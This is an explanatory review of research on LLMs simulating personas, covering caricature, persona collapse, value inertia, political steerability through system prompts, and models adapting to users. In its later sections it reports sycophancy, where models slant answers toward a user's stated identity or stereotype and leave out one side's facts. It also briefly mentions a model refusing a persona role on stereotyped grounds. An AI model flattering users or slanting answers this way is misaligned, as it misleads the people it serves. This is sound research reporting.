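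Wang and colleagues suggest that the groups that fared worst are the ones outsiders mention more than insiders do. White Americans, for example, rarely mention their own race, but other people mention it when they discuss whiteness.

In this test, flattening can look like misportrayal. If outsiders' imitations are more uniform than insiders' answers, a model that gives uniform answers will on average be closer to the imitations, even if its answers don't reflect an outsider's view of the group. Comparing average positions on the five-point scale avoids this problem, so it matters that Wang and colleagues looked for agreement across several measures. The 16 identities also included no religion or political party. The closest evidence on partisans is from Kang and colleagues, who found that detailed life stories moved models' answers toward how partisans see themselves.

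If labels are the problem, a cue that insiders attach to their own writing should help, and the most common such cue is a name. Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. This often moved the answers for Black men and Black women towards those of insiders, though not all the way, except when Llama 2 answered as a Black man. Names helped White personas less. Lutz and colleagues later found that surnames also brought the survey answers of five newer open models closer to real opinion. A name may suggest age and class as well as race, so *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) uses five names per persona and holds the other demographic variables fixed. Many identities have no associated names, and a surname gives little indication of, for example, whether a Catholic is conservative.

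### Loss of disagreement

Wang and colleagues used the same answers to test for flattening, measuring diversity in four ways: the share of an answer's words and word pairs that appeared in few other answers, the average distance between the answers' embeddings, the total variance of those embeddings, and the number of points on the five-point scale that the answers covered. On nearly every measure, all four models' answers were less diverse than those of the people they simulated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of the five points in 100 answers. Their nonbinary personas repeatedly complained that people ignored their pronouns, whereas real nonbinary participants also wrote about using more than one set of pronouns and about who "qualifies" as nonbinary.

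Wang and colleagues blame the way models learn to predict text, which they say rewards the most likely answer, but this explanation is doubtful. When real text follows a distribution p and the model predicts q, the average training loss is −Σ p log q, which is lowest when q equals p. If 60% of texts continue one way and 40% another, the model does best by giving those continuations probabilities of 60% and 40%, not 100% and 0%. Pre-training therefore favors preserving disagreement, though only the disagreement found in texts that mention the label. Post-training is a more likely cause, and Wang and colleagues also suspect it for the GPT models.

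### Persona collapse

Counting answers to one question at a time can miss a loss of variety in how answers combine across questions. A thousand simulated people might use every point on every scale and still fall into four or five types. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues call this persona collapse in *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026). They wrote 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, religion, job, hobbies, politics and personality. As each persona, eight models took a personality test, responded to a set of moral dilemmas and wrote three self-introductions.

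The personality test has 44 statements, which respondents rate from 1 to 5, so each persona's answers form a point in a 44-dimensional space. Xiao and colleagues compared the set of persona points with the set from 2,058 real Americans in three ways.

Coverage is the fraction of real people who have at least one persona nearby. A persona counts as nearby if it is no farther from the person than that person's k-th nearest human neighbour. Real people score 1 by construction because they are compared with themselves.

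Uniformity is about clumping. Take some personas and an equal number of random points from the region that the personas occupy, and measure the distance from each to the nearest (other) persona:

H = (sum of distances from random points) / (sum of distances from random points + sum of distances from personas)

If the personas are scattered at random, the two sums are about equal and H is close to 0.5. If they form tight clusters, each persona has a close neighbour while most random points fall in empty space, so H approaches 1.

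Complexity is the number of independent ways in which neighbouring personas differ. On a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours, while on a flat surface it quadruples the number. The estimate for each point uses the distances r₁, r₂, … rₖ to its k nearest neighbours:

dimension = −1 / [average of log(rᵢ / rₖ) over the nearer neighbours]

A population that varies only from "agreeable and calm" to "disagreeable and anxious" would score close to 1 even if it spanned the human distribution from one side to the other.

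The last two columns of the table concern individual personas, each assigned a Low, Neutral or High level for each of five personality traits. Fidelity is the rank correlation between the assigned level and the persona's score on the test. Separation is Cohen's d between the High and Low personas, averaged over the traits.

| | Coverage | Clustering (H) | Complexity | Fidelity | Separation (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
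| Real people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

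No model comes close to real people on all three population measures. Qwen3-4B's personas cover most of the human range but with half the complexity. CoSER-Llama-8B answered "3" to 84% of the statements. MiniMax-M2-Her scores very well on clustering and complexity, but its personas lie almost entirely outside the human range and barely follow their assigned traits.

All five models with a fidelity above 0.9 separated High from Low personas by more than six standard deviations, and psychologists call a difference of two "huge". A gap this large requires flattening, meaning little variation among personas at the same level, as well as exaggeration. Trait scores run from 1 to 5, so the High and Low averages can differ by at most four points. For Qwen3-32B to reach a gap of 13.7 standard deviations, the typical standard deviation among personas at the same level must be below about 0.3 points.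 A test that checks only whether each persona follows its instructions would rank this model first.

In the self-introductions, the models mentioned the persona's gender 89% of the time and country 86%, but age only 30% and social class 23%. HER-32B refused to play one accountant, partly on the grounds that a neurotic and disagreeable person was unlikely to have a stable accounting career.

### Whether extreme instructions are to blame

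Xiao and colleagues' prompt instructed the model to be "High" in neuroticism, which nobody tells a real person to be, and to make the persona's thoughts, judgments and reasoning all reflect the profile. A model that responds with ones and fives is arguably following those instructions.

The human benchmark also makes the models look worse than they are. A difference of two is huge between groups such as men and women, which aren't defined by personality, but groups defined by the trait itself differ far more. If a trait follows a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds of the population are about 4.1 standard deviations apart on this measure, and the top and bottom tenths about 8.5. If "High" means the top tenth, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B did not exaggerate, but the other three high-fidelity models still did.

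The clusters are harder to explain away. Xiao and colleagues also gave Qwen3-32B the profiles of the 2,058 real participants. In a two-dimensional map of the answers, the simulated people still formed separate clusters, while the real people were spread evenly.

*From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) tested the objection in politics by removing extreme statements from personas based on real respondents to an American election survey. If a respondent had rated a party or politician at 10 or below on a 100-point "feeling thermometer", the prompt said the persona "hates" them, and a rating of 90 or above became "love". With these statements, GPT-4o mini's personas overstated the gap between warmth towards their own party and warmth towards the other by 15 points, but without the statements the gap matched the survey.

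The objection is therefore right about the thermometer ratings. But removing the love and hate statements had almost no effect on how the personas described people in the two parties. Democratic personas still almost always called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and Republican personas said the same of Democrats. Those judgments softened only when the researchers also removed the sentence that stated the persona's party. Michailidis and colleagues suspect that salience explains this. A survey records that someone is a Democrat but not how often they think about it, whereas the same fact in a prompt acts as a standing instruction.

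Even ordinary survey descriptions produce both faults. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) gave three models descriptions of real respondents to three American surveys, covering age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, and compared the models' answers with the respondents' own. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in the real ones. Opinions on unrelated matters, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated. The newest and most capable model, GPT-6.1-Sol, did worst. In its answers, the parties were 2.2 times as far apart as in the real ones, and the spread within each party was 41% of the real spread. GPT-6.1-Sol answered the whole questionnaire at once, which may have made its answers follow a party line more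 closely, but the two open models answered each question separately and made the same errors to a lesser degree.

### Moral dilemmas

Xiao and colleagues' own results complicate the case. On their moral dilemmas, which were the 131 everyday conflicts that Liu and colleagues had used, political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's answers. If the models had caricatured political identity on these dilemmas, the personas' answers would have split along political lines.

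Even that may overstate the influence of ideology. If the models ignored the ideology label, its four values would still explain about 0.26% of the variance among 1,144 personas by chance. In six of the eight models, the label explained 0.2% or 0.3%.

A lack of variety in the answers explains only part of this. Qwen3-4B gave every persona the same answer on 17 of the dilemmas. But CoSER-Llama-8B, the most collapsed model on the personality test, spread its moral judgments widely over the five options, and ideology also explained only 0.3% of their variance. The rest must have come from other attributes or from randomness.

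This is good evidence against the claim that a political label always produces a political caricature. To know whether the models were right to ignore the label, we would need judgments from real people of each ideology. Politics may have little to do with how people judge a quarrel between flatmates, but if it does affect their judgments, the models responded too little to the label.

It is also unclear why Liu and colleagues found consistent effects of ideology on the same dilemmas. They used larger models, gave each persona six attributes rather than the 26 that Xiao and colleagues used, and told the models to reflect all six. Xiao and colleagues told the models to judge as "an impartial, third-person observer", which is close to telling them to leave politics out of it. An effect can also be consistent yet explain very little of the variance.

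The contrast with party politics fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that specific topics produce less caricature than broad ones, since a detailed story gives the model more than the identity to respond to. But Kim and colleagues' driverless-car dilemmas were also specific, and GPT-4o still exaggerated political differences. Kim and colleagues used a single label as the persona, while Xiao and colleagues' personas had 25 other attributes, which perhaps diluted the politics. Michailidis and colleagues found no dilution when they added a love or hatred of soccer to their personas, but one extra sentence is a weak test of the effect of 25 attributes.

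### Remedies

Adding detail to a prompt doesn't always reduce caricature, although Kang and colleagues succeeded with life stories. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, gave models the profiles and past posts of 1,186 real X users who had argued about the 2024 American election. Compared with a bare political label, this raised the share of DeepSeek's replies that matched a Republican user's politics from about 45% to 95%. But when DeepSeek played politically neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. The added context also made the models' replies more toxic, and the models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones. The results may differ from Kang's because political posts show people at their most partisan, while life stories are mostly about other things.

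Xiao and colleagues found that neither using more personas nor further training fixed the collapse. Going from 50 to 1,100 personas hardly improved coverage or complexity. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on literary characters cut its coverage from 0.47 to 0.16. A further round of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good responses, made a Qwen model's personas more complex but moved them further from real people. Switching off Qwen3-32B's step-by-step thinking changed little. The models were mostly small and open. All had already been through post-training, so the experiment can't show whether post-training caused the collapse.

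To reduce stereotyping, Jeoung and colleagues tried explaining the bias to the model, asking it for reasons, and having it revise its first answer. All three greatly reduced GPT-4's tendency to overweight the answers most typical of one party, but they had little effect on Qwen2.5-72B's answers to the policy questions, where that tendency was already weak.

Another approach is to make the answers more random by raising the model's temperature setting. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's until it wrote nonsense, and its answers were still less diverse than people's on three of the four measures. But real people who disagree with their party on an issue tend to go on disagreeing. Bang and colleagues compared people's answers ten days apart and found that they had switched sides on an issue in 8.1% of cases. A Qwen model switched in 15 to 18% of cases when the researchers used higher temperature,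 longer backstories or an instruction not to follow the party line. These methods had made the sample look less partisan mainly by making each simulated person less consistent. When the researchers forced the personas to answer consistently, most of the improvement vanished.

Bang and colleagues instead give each persona lasting quirks. A Democrat might rarely follow politics, care a great deal about tradition, and be somewhat more conservative on climate than "most people who share your general politics". They assign these quirks at random, giving more to personas who pay little attention to politics, because political scientists have found that such people hold less consistent views. They then adjust the answers to match real totals for each party. At equal levels of consistency, this method reproduced the correlations between people's opinions better than every other method they tried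 on the two open models.

Part of the success comes from that adjustment, which removes the exaggerated gap between parties by supplying the true figures. Researchers can make this adjustment only if they already have a survey of the group. On GPT-6.1-Sol, once both methods had the party totals, the quirks did worse than telling the model that real people often hold mixed views.

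## The view that the model's own values persist under any identity

Other researchers make the opposite complaint, that a declared identity barely changes a model's answers. A model told to be a Buddhist clerk or an Orthodox farmer may sound different but make much the same judgments as it would by default. The view requires only that the model's answers to moral questions lean the same way whatever identity the prompt declares, not that the model has convictions.

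### Answers from hundreds of random personas

Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, tested this with random personas. They gave each persona a sex, age, income, family situation, education, job, ethnic group, religion and country, with equal odds for every option in a category. One was a divorced Black Muslim farm manager, born in Macao and living in Italy, with no schooling after early childhood and an income of ten out of ten. Equal odds give every group enough members to compare, but they produce people a real survey would almost never find.

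Seven models (three versions of Claude 3, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 3) answered two questionnaires as 200 of these personas. These were the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Portrait Values Questionnaire, whose 57 statements about what matters to a person cover ten values, such as tradition, power and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Both offered six answer options. On average, a model chose the same option for about 60% of its answers, and in some cases for more than 95%.

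Lee and colleagues used two measures for each moral foundation. The inertia index shows how concentrated the answers are across personas:

I = 1 − H / log₂ 6

H is the entropy of the answers. The index is 0 if the answers spread evenly over the six options and 1 if they are all the same. An even split between two options gives 1 − 1/2.585, or 0.61.

Steerability compares the model's default answers (P) with its answers under the personas (Q), using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

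JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

Steerability is 0 if the distributions of the model's default answers and its personas' answers are identical, and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose a model always answers "very relevant" by default, while its personas give that answer 60% of the time and the next one down 40% of the time. Its steerability would be 0.24.

The table gives the averages over the seven models. Its last column shows susceptibility, the spread of average ratings between personas, averaged over the 15 newer models that Costa and colleagues tested.

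| Foundation | Inertia index | Steerability | Susceptibility in newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Care | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Loyalty | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Purity | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.98 |

Care and fairness are the foundations that move least on all three measures, in two separate sets of models and personas. The pattern is less consistent in individual models. The inertia index is highest for care and fairness in all seven models, but Lee and colleagues report steerability separately for six models, and in three of those another foundation moved less than care or fairness did.

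### How much of this is inertia

Some of the evidence that Lee and colleagues offer is weaker than it looks. They repeated the experiment with two more sets of 200 personas, found that each model's average scores correlated at about 0.99 between sets, and concluded that the bias lies in the models. But three random samples of 200 people from any population, such as Italians, would also have much the same average values, however much the people disagreed with one another. The order in which a model ranks the values was also nearly the same with and without personas (rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98), but this too is a comparison of averages, which can stay the same when some personas raise a score and others lower it.

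The concentration of answers on care and fairness is better evidence, but it needs a comparison with human answers, which Lee and colleagues don't provide. More than 90% of the answers from Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o strongly agreed that hurting a defenseless animal is among the worst things a person can do. Most people would presumably agree too. In the human ratings that Smith-Vaniz and colleagues used, liberals and conservatives also differed less on care and fairness than on authority and purity, so an accurate simulation would show part of the same pattern. The default scores of Costa and colleagues' models averaged 4.1 for care and 4.4 for fairness on a scale that ends at 5, so a persona could not raise them much.

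The test's format also affects the scores. When Lee and colleagues shuffled the presentation order for 60 personas, care still scored above authority, but the gap shrank from 1.13 points to 0.22.

Evidence on religion has been limited so far, but a persona's religion changed some answers considerably. In three models (Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Command-R+), personas with no religion averaged 2.48 on tradition, compared with 3.76 for Protestants, 3.89 for Catholics, 4.22 for Muslims and 4.32 for Orthodox Christians. The largest difference between any two religious groups had a Cohen's d of 1.42 on tradition but only 0.32 on universalism. Differences between men and women were at most 0.17 on every value.

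Lee and colleagues call this selective permeability, and they warn that the effect of religion may reflect a stereotype. The questionnaire may also produce part of the effect, because it asks how important it is to follow the customs of one's family or religion. Even without information about Orthodox Christians, a model can predict that a religious person will agree with that more than a non-religious one. Without figures from real believers, nobody can tell whether 1.42 is too large or 0.32 too small.

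### Consistency within a persona and movement between personas

A model can give steady answers because it sticks to its default or because it has a firm idea of how each persona would answer. Costa and colleagues' robustness and susceptibility separate these cases. For a single question, let σ be the standard deviation of repeated ratings under one persona, and τ that of the average ratings across personas. Then:

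Robustness R = 1 / (average σ over all personas and questions)

Susceptibility S = average τ over all questions

In an invented example, a model answers one question four times as a soldier (4, 4, 5, 5) and four times as an artist (2, 2, 3, 3). Within each persona the standard deviation is 0.58, so R is 1/0.58, or 1.7. The two averages, 4.5 and 2.5, are each one point from their midpoint, so S is 1. A second model that always answered 4 as the soldier and 2 as the artist would have the same S but an infinite R. A third model that always answered 3, whatever the persona, would also have an infinite R, but its S would be zero. Only the third model shows inertia, so high robustness is not evidence for the view.

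This matters for reading the ranking of model families:

| Family | Robustness | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 92–108 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 10–28 | 0.81–1.04 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 10–14 | 0.66–0.83 |
| Llama 4 | 4.4–4.6 | 0.67–0.71 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3–4.1 | 0.70–0.79 |
| Grok 4 | 3.3 | 0.77–0.92 |

The Claude models are about 30 times as robust as the lowest families, yet their answers move between personas about as much as those of other models. The absolute difference in robustness is less dramatic than the factor of 30 suggests. On a scale of 0 to 5, the standard deviation of repeated ratings is about 0.01 points for Claude and 0.3 for Grok. Costa and colleagues also ran the test at a very low temperature, and robustness falls quickly as the temperature rises, while susceptibility, the movement between personas, changes much less.

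In the latest version of the paper, model size has no effect on robustness. Larger models in the same series tend to be slightly more susceptible, by 0.056 points for each step up in size, but this trend isn't statistically significant (p = 0.15). Model family accounts for 96% of the variation in robustness, measured on a logarithmic scale. It accounts for 54% of the variation in susceptibility, which isn't statistically significant either, although with only 15 models in six families, a real difference could go undetected.

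Costa and colleagues infer from these patterns that post-training determines robustness and pre-training determines susceptibility. They suggest that Claude's training, in which the model criticises its own answers against written principles, gives it a clearer idea of how each persona would judge. Lee and colleagues attribute the inertia of care and fairness to both the training text and post-training. Neither group compared a base model with its post-trained version, so these explanations remain guesses.

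Individual personas can shift a model's scores much further than a typical susceptibility of 0.78 suggests. Most of Costa and colleagues' 100 personas describe jobs and hobbies, but one is a traditionalist who believes that people should celebrate Christmas only in December. Averaged over all the models, this persona raised the purity score from a default of 1.95 to 4.40 and the authority score from 2.55 to 4.58, while the care score barely changed, from 4.11 to 4.20. Because a view about the date of Christmas has little to do with purity, the models were probably reacting to the word "traditionalist". This looks more like exaggerating a stereotype than keeping their default values.

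### Evidence of much larger shifts

Studies of political ideology show shifts that are hard to reconcile with a strong form of the view. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) used 200,000 personas from the collection that Costa and colleagues used. Seven open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), answered the Political Compass Test as each persona. The test has 62 statements and places a respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

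Bernardelle and colleagues divided this space into a grid and measured coverage, the share of cells that contained at least one persona. Coverage was 14 to 35% for the four small models and 37 to 49% for the three large ones. However, a single persona out of 200,000 is enough to fill a cell. From the small to the large version of Llama 3.1, coverage rose from 35 to 49%, but the average distance of a persona from the centre of the group fell slightly, from 1.52 to 1.45 points. A few personas were further out in the larger model, while the typical one stayed about where it was. In Qwen 2.5, both figures rose. Bernardelle and colleagues warn against inferring a general law about size from these comparisons. In every model, most personas stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the space.

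The researchers then added an ideology to each description. Adding "right-authoritarian" moved the large models 4.7 to 5.6 points to the right and 6.9 to 7.2 points towards authority, on axes that run from −10 to 10. Adding "left-libertarian" moved them only 0.9 to 1.8 points to the left and 1.9 to 2.4 points towards liberty. It moved three of the four small models to the right economically, possibly because "libertarian" in its American sense means a supporter of free markets.

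In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) tested newer commercial models with far stronger prompts. They wrote 12 ideological personas of 70 to 250 words and put each in the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot's operator places before the conversation. Each persona was economically left, economically right, socially authoritarian or socially libertarian, at one of three levels of intensity. The personas addressed the model with phrases such as "You believe", and the most authoritarian one began with "Order sanctified, control as salvation." Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, responded to 70 political statements ten times under each persona and ten times without a persona.

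The strongest authoritarian persona lowered the models' average score from about 56 to about 6 on a scale from 0 (authority) to 100 (liberty). Prompt length does not explain the shift, since a neutral persona of the same length moved DeepSeek by 4 points, compared with 38 for the extreme political personas.

Bućan and colleagues also found that the persona accounted for 88% of the variation in answers on economic questions and 93% on questions of progress and tradition, while the model accounted for less than 3% on both. The claim that the prompt, not the model, determines the answer is based on this comparison. Another 5 to 8% of the variation came from differences in how models responded to particular personas.

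These percentages depend heavily on which prompts the researchers chose. Suppose differences between models contribute 3 units of variance. If extreme prompts contribute 97 units, the models' share is 3%. If mild prompts contribute 3 units, the models' share is 50%, even though the models are the same. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the persona's large share is partly a product of their design, but deny this for the model's small share, because a model whose answers stayed the same across personas would have raised it. They are right that the result rules out models generally keeping the same answers, but the model's share still has to shrink as the prompts become more extreme.

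Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found the opposite in 26 models. Bućan and colleagues explain that this study kept the persona fixed and varied the questionnaire's wording, and that the model then accounted for more than 90% of the variation. The two results are compatible because models have different default positions that persist when the questions are reworded, but a page of ideology in the prompt overrides them.

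Some of the change that Bućan and colleagues measured also came from models choosing the neutral option less often. With no persona, the models chose it 38% of the time on average, and Qwen3.6 Max chose it 82% of the time. Under the most radical left-wing persona, the average fell to 2%. An extreme prompt may therefore supply opinions where the model had expressed none, which is different from overturning a value.

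A model's default position also affects how far a persona can move it. Bućan and colleagues found that the most extreme right-wing economic persona moved the models 52 points on average, while the most extreme left-wing one moved them 38. The models still ended up closer to the left-wing extreme (8 points away) than to the right-wing one (11 points away) because they had started nearer to it. The larger shifts towards the authoritarian right that Bernardelle and colleagues found may also be partly due to where the models started.

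Even these prompts did not always work as intended. On the economic axis, five of the seven models gave less left-wing answers under the radical left-wing persona than under the intermediate one. When Bućan and colleagues combined positions in a single persona, the models matched left-wing progressive and right-wing traditional personas more easily than mixed ones. That could be a limit of the models or of the questionnaire, whose items may tie the positions together.

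### Why small and large shifts can both be real

The studies used very different prompts. The table lists them roughly in order of how directly they specify the model's answer.

| Identity in the prompt | Shift in the answers |
|---|---|
| Sex, within a random profile (Lee and colleagues) | At most 0.17 standard deviations on any value |
| Religion, within a random profile (Lee and colleagues) | Up to 1.42 standard deviations on tradition, and 0.50 or less on other values |
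| Mostly a job or hobby (Costa and colleagues) | Typical spread of 0.66 to 1.04 points on a scale of 0 to 5 |
| A job or hobby plus "right-authoritarian" (Bernardelle and colleagues) | 5 to 7 points on scales of −10 to 10, in large models |
| A long statement of authoritarian belief (Bućan and colleagues) | From about 56 to 6 on a scale of 0 to 100 |

A person's sex is a weak predictor of their moral views, so a model may be right to ignore it. The label "right-authoritarian" strongly predicts how someone would answer a political questionnaire, and a paragraph that begins "You believe" practically gives the model the answers. A large shift in answers under these prompts shows that the model follows instructions, but not that it would judge assisted dying differently if the prompt declared a Catholic identity.

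Long profiles differ because they combine many attributes, which may push the model's answers in different directions or dilute one another's effects. The farm manager from Macao, for example, has a religion, an income, a marital status and two countries. This may explain why ideology accounted for at most 0.5% of the variance in responses to Xiao and colleagues' moral dilemmas.

Averages can also hide changes in a model's answers. To use invented numbers, a model might answer 3 on a question about tradition by default, 2 as a non-religious persona and 4 as an Orthodox one. Each persona shifts the answer by a full point, but with equal numbers of each, the average is still 3. Lee and colleagues' figures for tradition show roughly this pattern, with non-religious personas well below religious ones. Costa and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the spread between personas. But their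 figure combines the Christmas traditionalist with dozens of engineers and music lovers, who give a model little reason to change its answers, so it can still hide a shift in the traditionalist's answers.

Inertia and caricature can also occur in the same model. In Kim and colleagues' driverless-car dilemmas, GPT-4o's answers barely changed with a persona's age but changed too much with its politics. The age result is better evidence of inertia than anything in Lee and colleagues' experiment, because it has a human benchmark. But a general resistance to adopting personas can't explain it, since the model responded so strongly to politics.

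None of these experiments can rule out the strongest version of the view, in which the model keeps its own values while it plays an authoritarian, because a questionnaire answered in character records only the performance. The experiments can test whether the model's answers stay near its defaults under any identity. This is false for explicit ideologies and roughly right for many demographic details. It is plausible for care and fairness under ordinary personas, but nobody has yet shown that the models' answers vary less across personas than the answers of the corresponding people do.

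### Whether persistence is a fault or a merit

For a social scientist who wants simulated respondents, persistence is a fault. If real groups disagree about authority or tradition but the model answers similarly for all of them, it misrepresents them. Its answers will also be skewed towards its default, which is usually left-libertarian on political questionnaires. Persistence is a fault for care and fairness too, because a researcher who studies people indifferent to cruelty needs a model that can answer as they would.

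Users of a chatbot that gives advice, by contrast, may reasonably expect it to take suffering seriously whatever character the operator has given it. Lee and colleagues therefore consider inertia on care and fairness desirable, and add that letting a persona's sex or income change how much weight the model gives to harm would be closer to discrimination than to representation. Their experiment offers only limited reassurance about safety, though, because they used harmless personas and didn't try to break the model's safeguards. A high score for care on a questionnaire also doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse a harmful request.

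Lee and colleagues propose a compromise in which a model's answers vary with an attribute when it actually correlates with a value among people, as religion does with tradition, but stay stable on values that matter for safety. But some values belong in both groups. Liberals and conservatives differ in how strongly they endorse care and fairness, so a model can't both represent that difference and hold its answers fixed. Developers could avoid the conflict by deciding based on the task, not the value, whether an identity should change the answer. The model would then report accurately how a conservative Catholic would answer, but keep the same concern for harm when advising that Catholic or giving advice under that persona.

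Bućan and colleagues see a case for models whose positions shift easily, because a model that adapts to its users' values doesn't impose its developer's values on everyone. But the same flexibility gives power to whoever writes the system prompt, often a company whose instructions the user never sees. Software may also build the user's profile from past conversations, so that nobody has deliberately chosen the resulting position. Persistent values protect users from this hidden influence but give them all the developer's default. Bućan and colleagues worry more about positions that a prompt cannot get a model to take than about its default position, since an operator can change the default with a prompt, while only further training or a change inside the model can extend its range.

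## The view that the model adapts to its user

On the adaptation view, when a user writes "I am a conservative", the model treats this as evidence of the user's views and shifts its answer toward them. The answer still depends on who is asking, though the model's idea of conservatives may be crude and its default answers may lean left.

If the model adapts to its user, a user's declared identity should shift the model's answers towards the user even when an operator has given it a character of its own. None of the other three views predicts this.

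### How training can reward agreement

Perez, Ringer and colleagues reported sycophancy in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), using test questions written by language models. Sharma, Tong and colleagues showed in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that assistants also shift their free-form answers towards users' stated views.

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, traces the tendency to adapt to the user to post-training. Human raters rank several answers to the same prompt. Developers train a second model to predict the rankings, then adjust the assistant until that model scores its answers highly. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the assistant learns to agree with its users.

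Rewarding a model for agreement explains why it agrees with an opinion the user has stated. If the user says only "I am a conservative", the model must also infer the user's opinion before it can give a conservative answer on the minimum wage. Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation. People often talk politics with those who share their views, so a statement of identity in the training text may make a like-minded reply more probable, even without a reward for agreement. Neither Timoneda nor Fu and colleagues compared base models with post-trained ones, so their results fit both explanations.

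### Identity and opinion as separate triggers

Fu and colleagues tested whether a model's responses change when the user has an identity but has expressed no opinion. Their dilemmas covered topics such as trade, surveillance and foreign aid, and were accompanied by short events. In one event, stricter air-quality rules raise investment in renewable energy by 22% and factories' compliance costs by 12%. Thirteen models commented on the events under four conditions: the event alone, the event with the user's identity, the event with a first-person opinion from an unidentified user, and all three together.

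The identities came from a Pew Research Center typology that sorts Americans into nine political groups, from the Progressive Left to Faith and Flag Conservatives. The model received a paragraph about the relevant group, which gives far more information than "I am a conservative." The paragraph on Faith and Flag Conservatives describes them as older, mostly white and highly religious, and gives their views on abortion, same-sex marriage and military strength.

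Given only this paragraph, all 13 models moved towards the user's side. Replies from Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-4.7 shifted by as much as 9 points to the right and 7 to the left on the scale from −10 to +10. Fu and colleagues measured the gap between each model's rightward and leftward shifts. For identity, the gap was 15.8 points in Kimi-K2.5 and 14.4 in GLM-4.7, but only 4.6 in Llama-3.3-70B and 4.0 in Mistral Small 3.2.

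The order of the models nearly reversed when users stated opinions. Llama-3.3-70B had a gap of 10.3 points and Mistral Small 8.3, while Qwen3-32B had a gap of only 1.1. Kimi-K2.5 moved against the user, with a gap of −5.2, so it leaned left when the user argued for the right. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between the two gaps was −0.76.

A single trait of agreeableness can't explain this result, because a highly agreeable model would follow both identities and opinions. Kimi-K2.5 is especially hard to describe as a flatterer. The prompt may explain some of its behaviour. It described the model as "providing an analysis for a user whose background is provided below" and included an instruction not to mention the user's social category. This could reasonably be read as a request to write for a particular readership, and the second instruction meant that the model would do so without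 saying so.

Some models may have taken the user's identity as their own. Six of the 13 models moved less far right for Faith and Flag Conservatives than for Committed Conservatives, a less extreme group. Fu and colleagues read some of the replies and found that the more extreme profile led to detached analysis instead of replies that spoke as the persona. If the models did speak as the persona when replying to other users, they were treating the user's identity partly as their own.

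### When identity and opinion appear together

When the prompt included both an identity and an opinion, each model's average shift, ignoring direction, was between 3.8 and 7.1 points. The shifts that each caused alone would add up to between 6.6 and 10.5. The combined shift was usually close to the larger of the two separate shifts, even when identity and opinion pointed the same way. This may be because they carry much the same information. For example, a user who identifies as conservative is already likely to oppose regulation, so stating that opinion adds little. The ends of the scale may also have limited some shifts.

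The most troubling result is that models sometimes moved away from a user's stated opinion when it conflicted with the views of the user's group. When a Committed Conservative expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi-K2.5 moved 6.9 points to the right and GPT-OSS-120B moved 6.8. Taken at face value, these shifts mean the models responded to the stereotype rather than to what the user had said.

However, this evidence is shaky. The three judges agreed less about these replies than about the others, with rank correlations as low as 0.38. GPT-4.1 wrote the opinions in the voice of each group, and it didn't always argue the assigned side. In one published example, it had to write a right-leaning opinion on parental leave for a member of the Outsider Left, but the text ends with "Isn't it time we made real paid leave a right, not a favor?" If the supposedly left-leaning texts by conservatives also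 moved towards their group's position, the models may have been following the user's words after all. Fu and colleagues report human checks of the facts and voice in these texts, but not of which side each text argues.

The judges also flagged replies that treated one side as the only defensible one. These made up 18% of replies when the prompt gave only the event, 30% when it included an identity and 38% when it included an opinion. The share of replies that left out one side's facts rose in the same order, from 9% to 20% and 28%. An identity can therefore shift a reply a lot while leaving it looking more balanced than a stated opinion would, and a user who hasn't argued for anything has little reason to look for a slant.

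### A persona does not shield the model from its user

The adaptation view predicts that a user will still shift the replies of a model that has a persona, and Fu and colleagues' test of five models supports this. The persona, one of three Pew identities, accounted for 11 to 25% of the variance in the replies' political position, but for at most 1.3% of the variance in how far the user moved them. A model with a conservative persona starts further right, and a progressive user then moves it about as far as they would without the persona.

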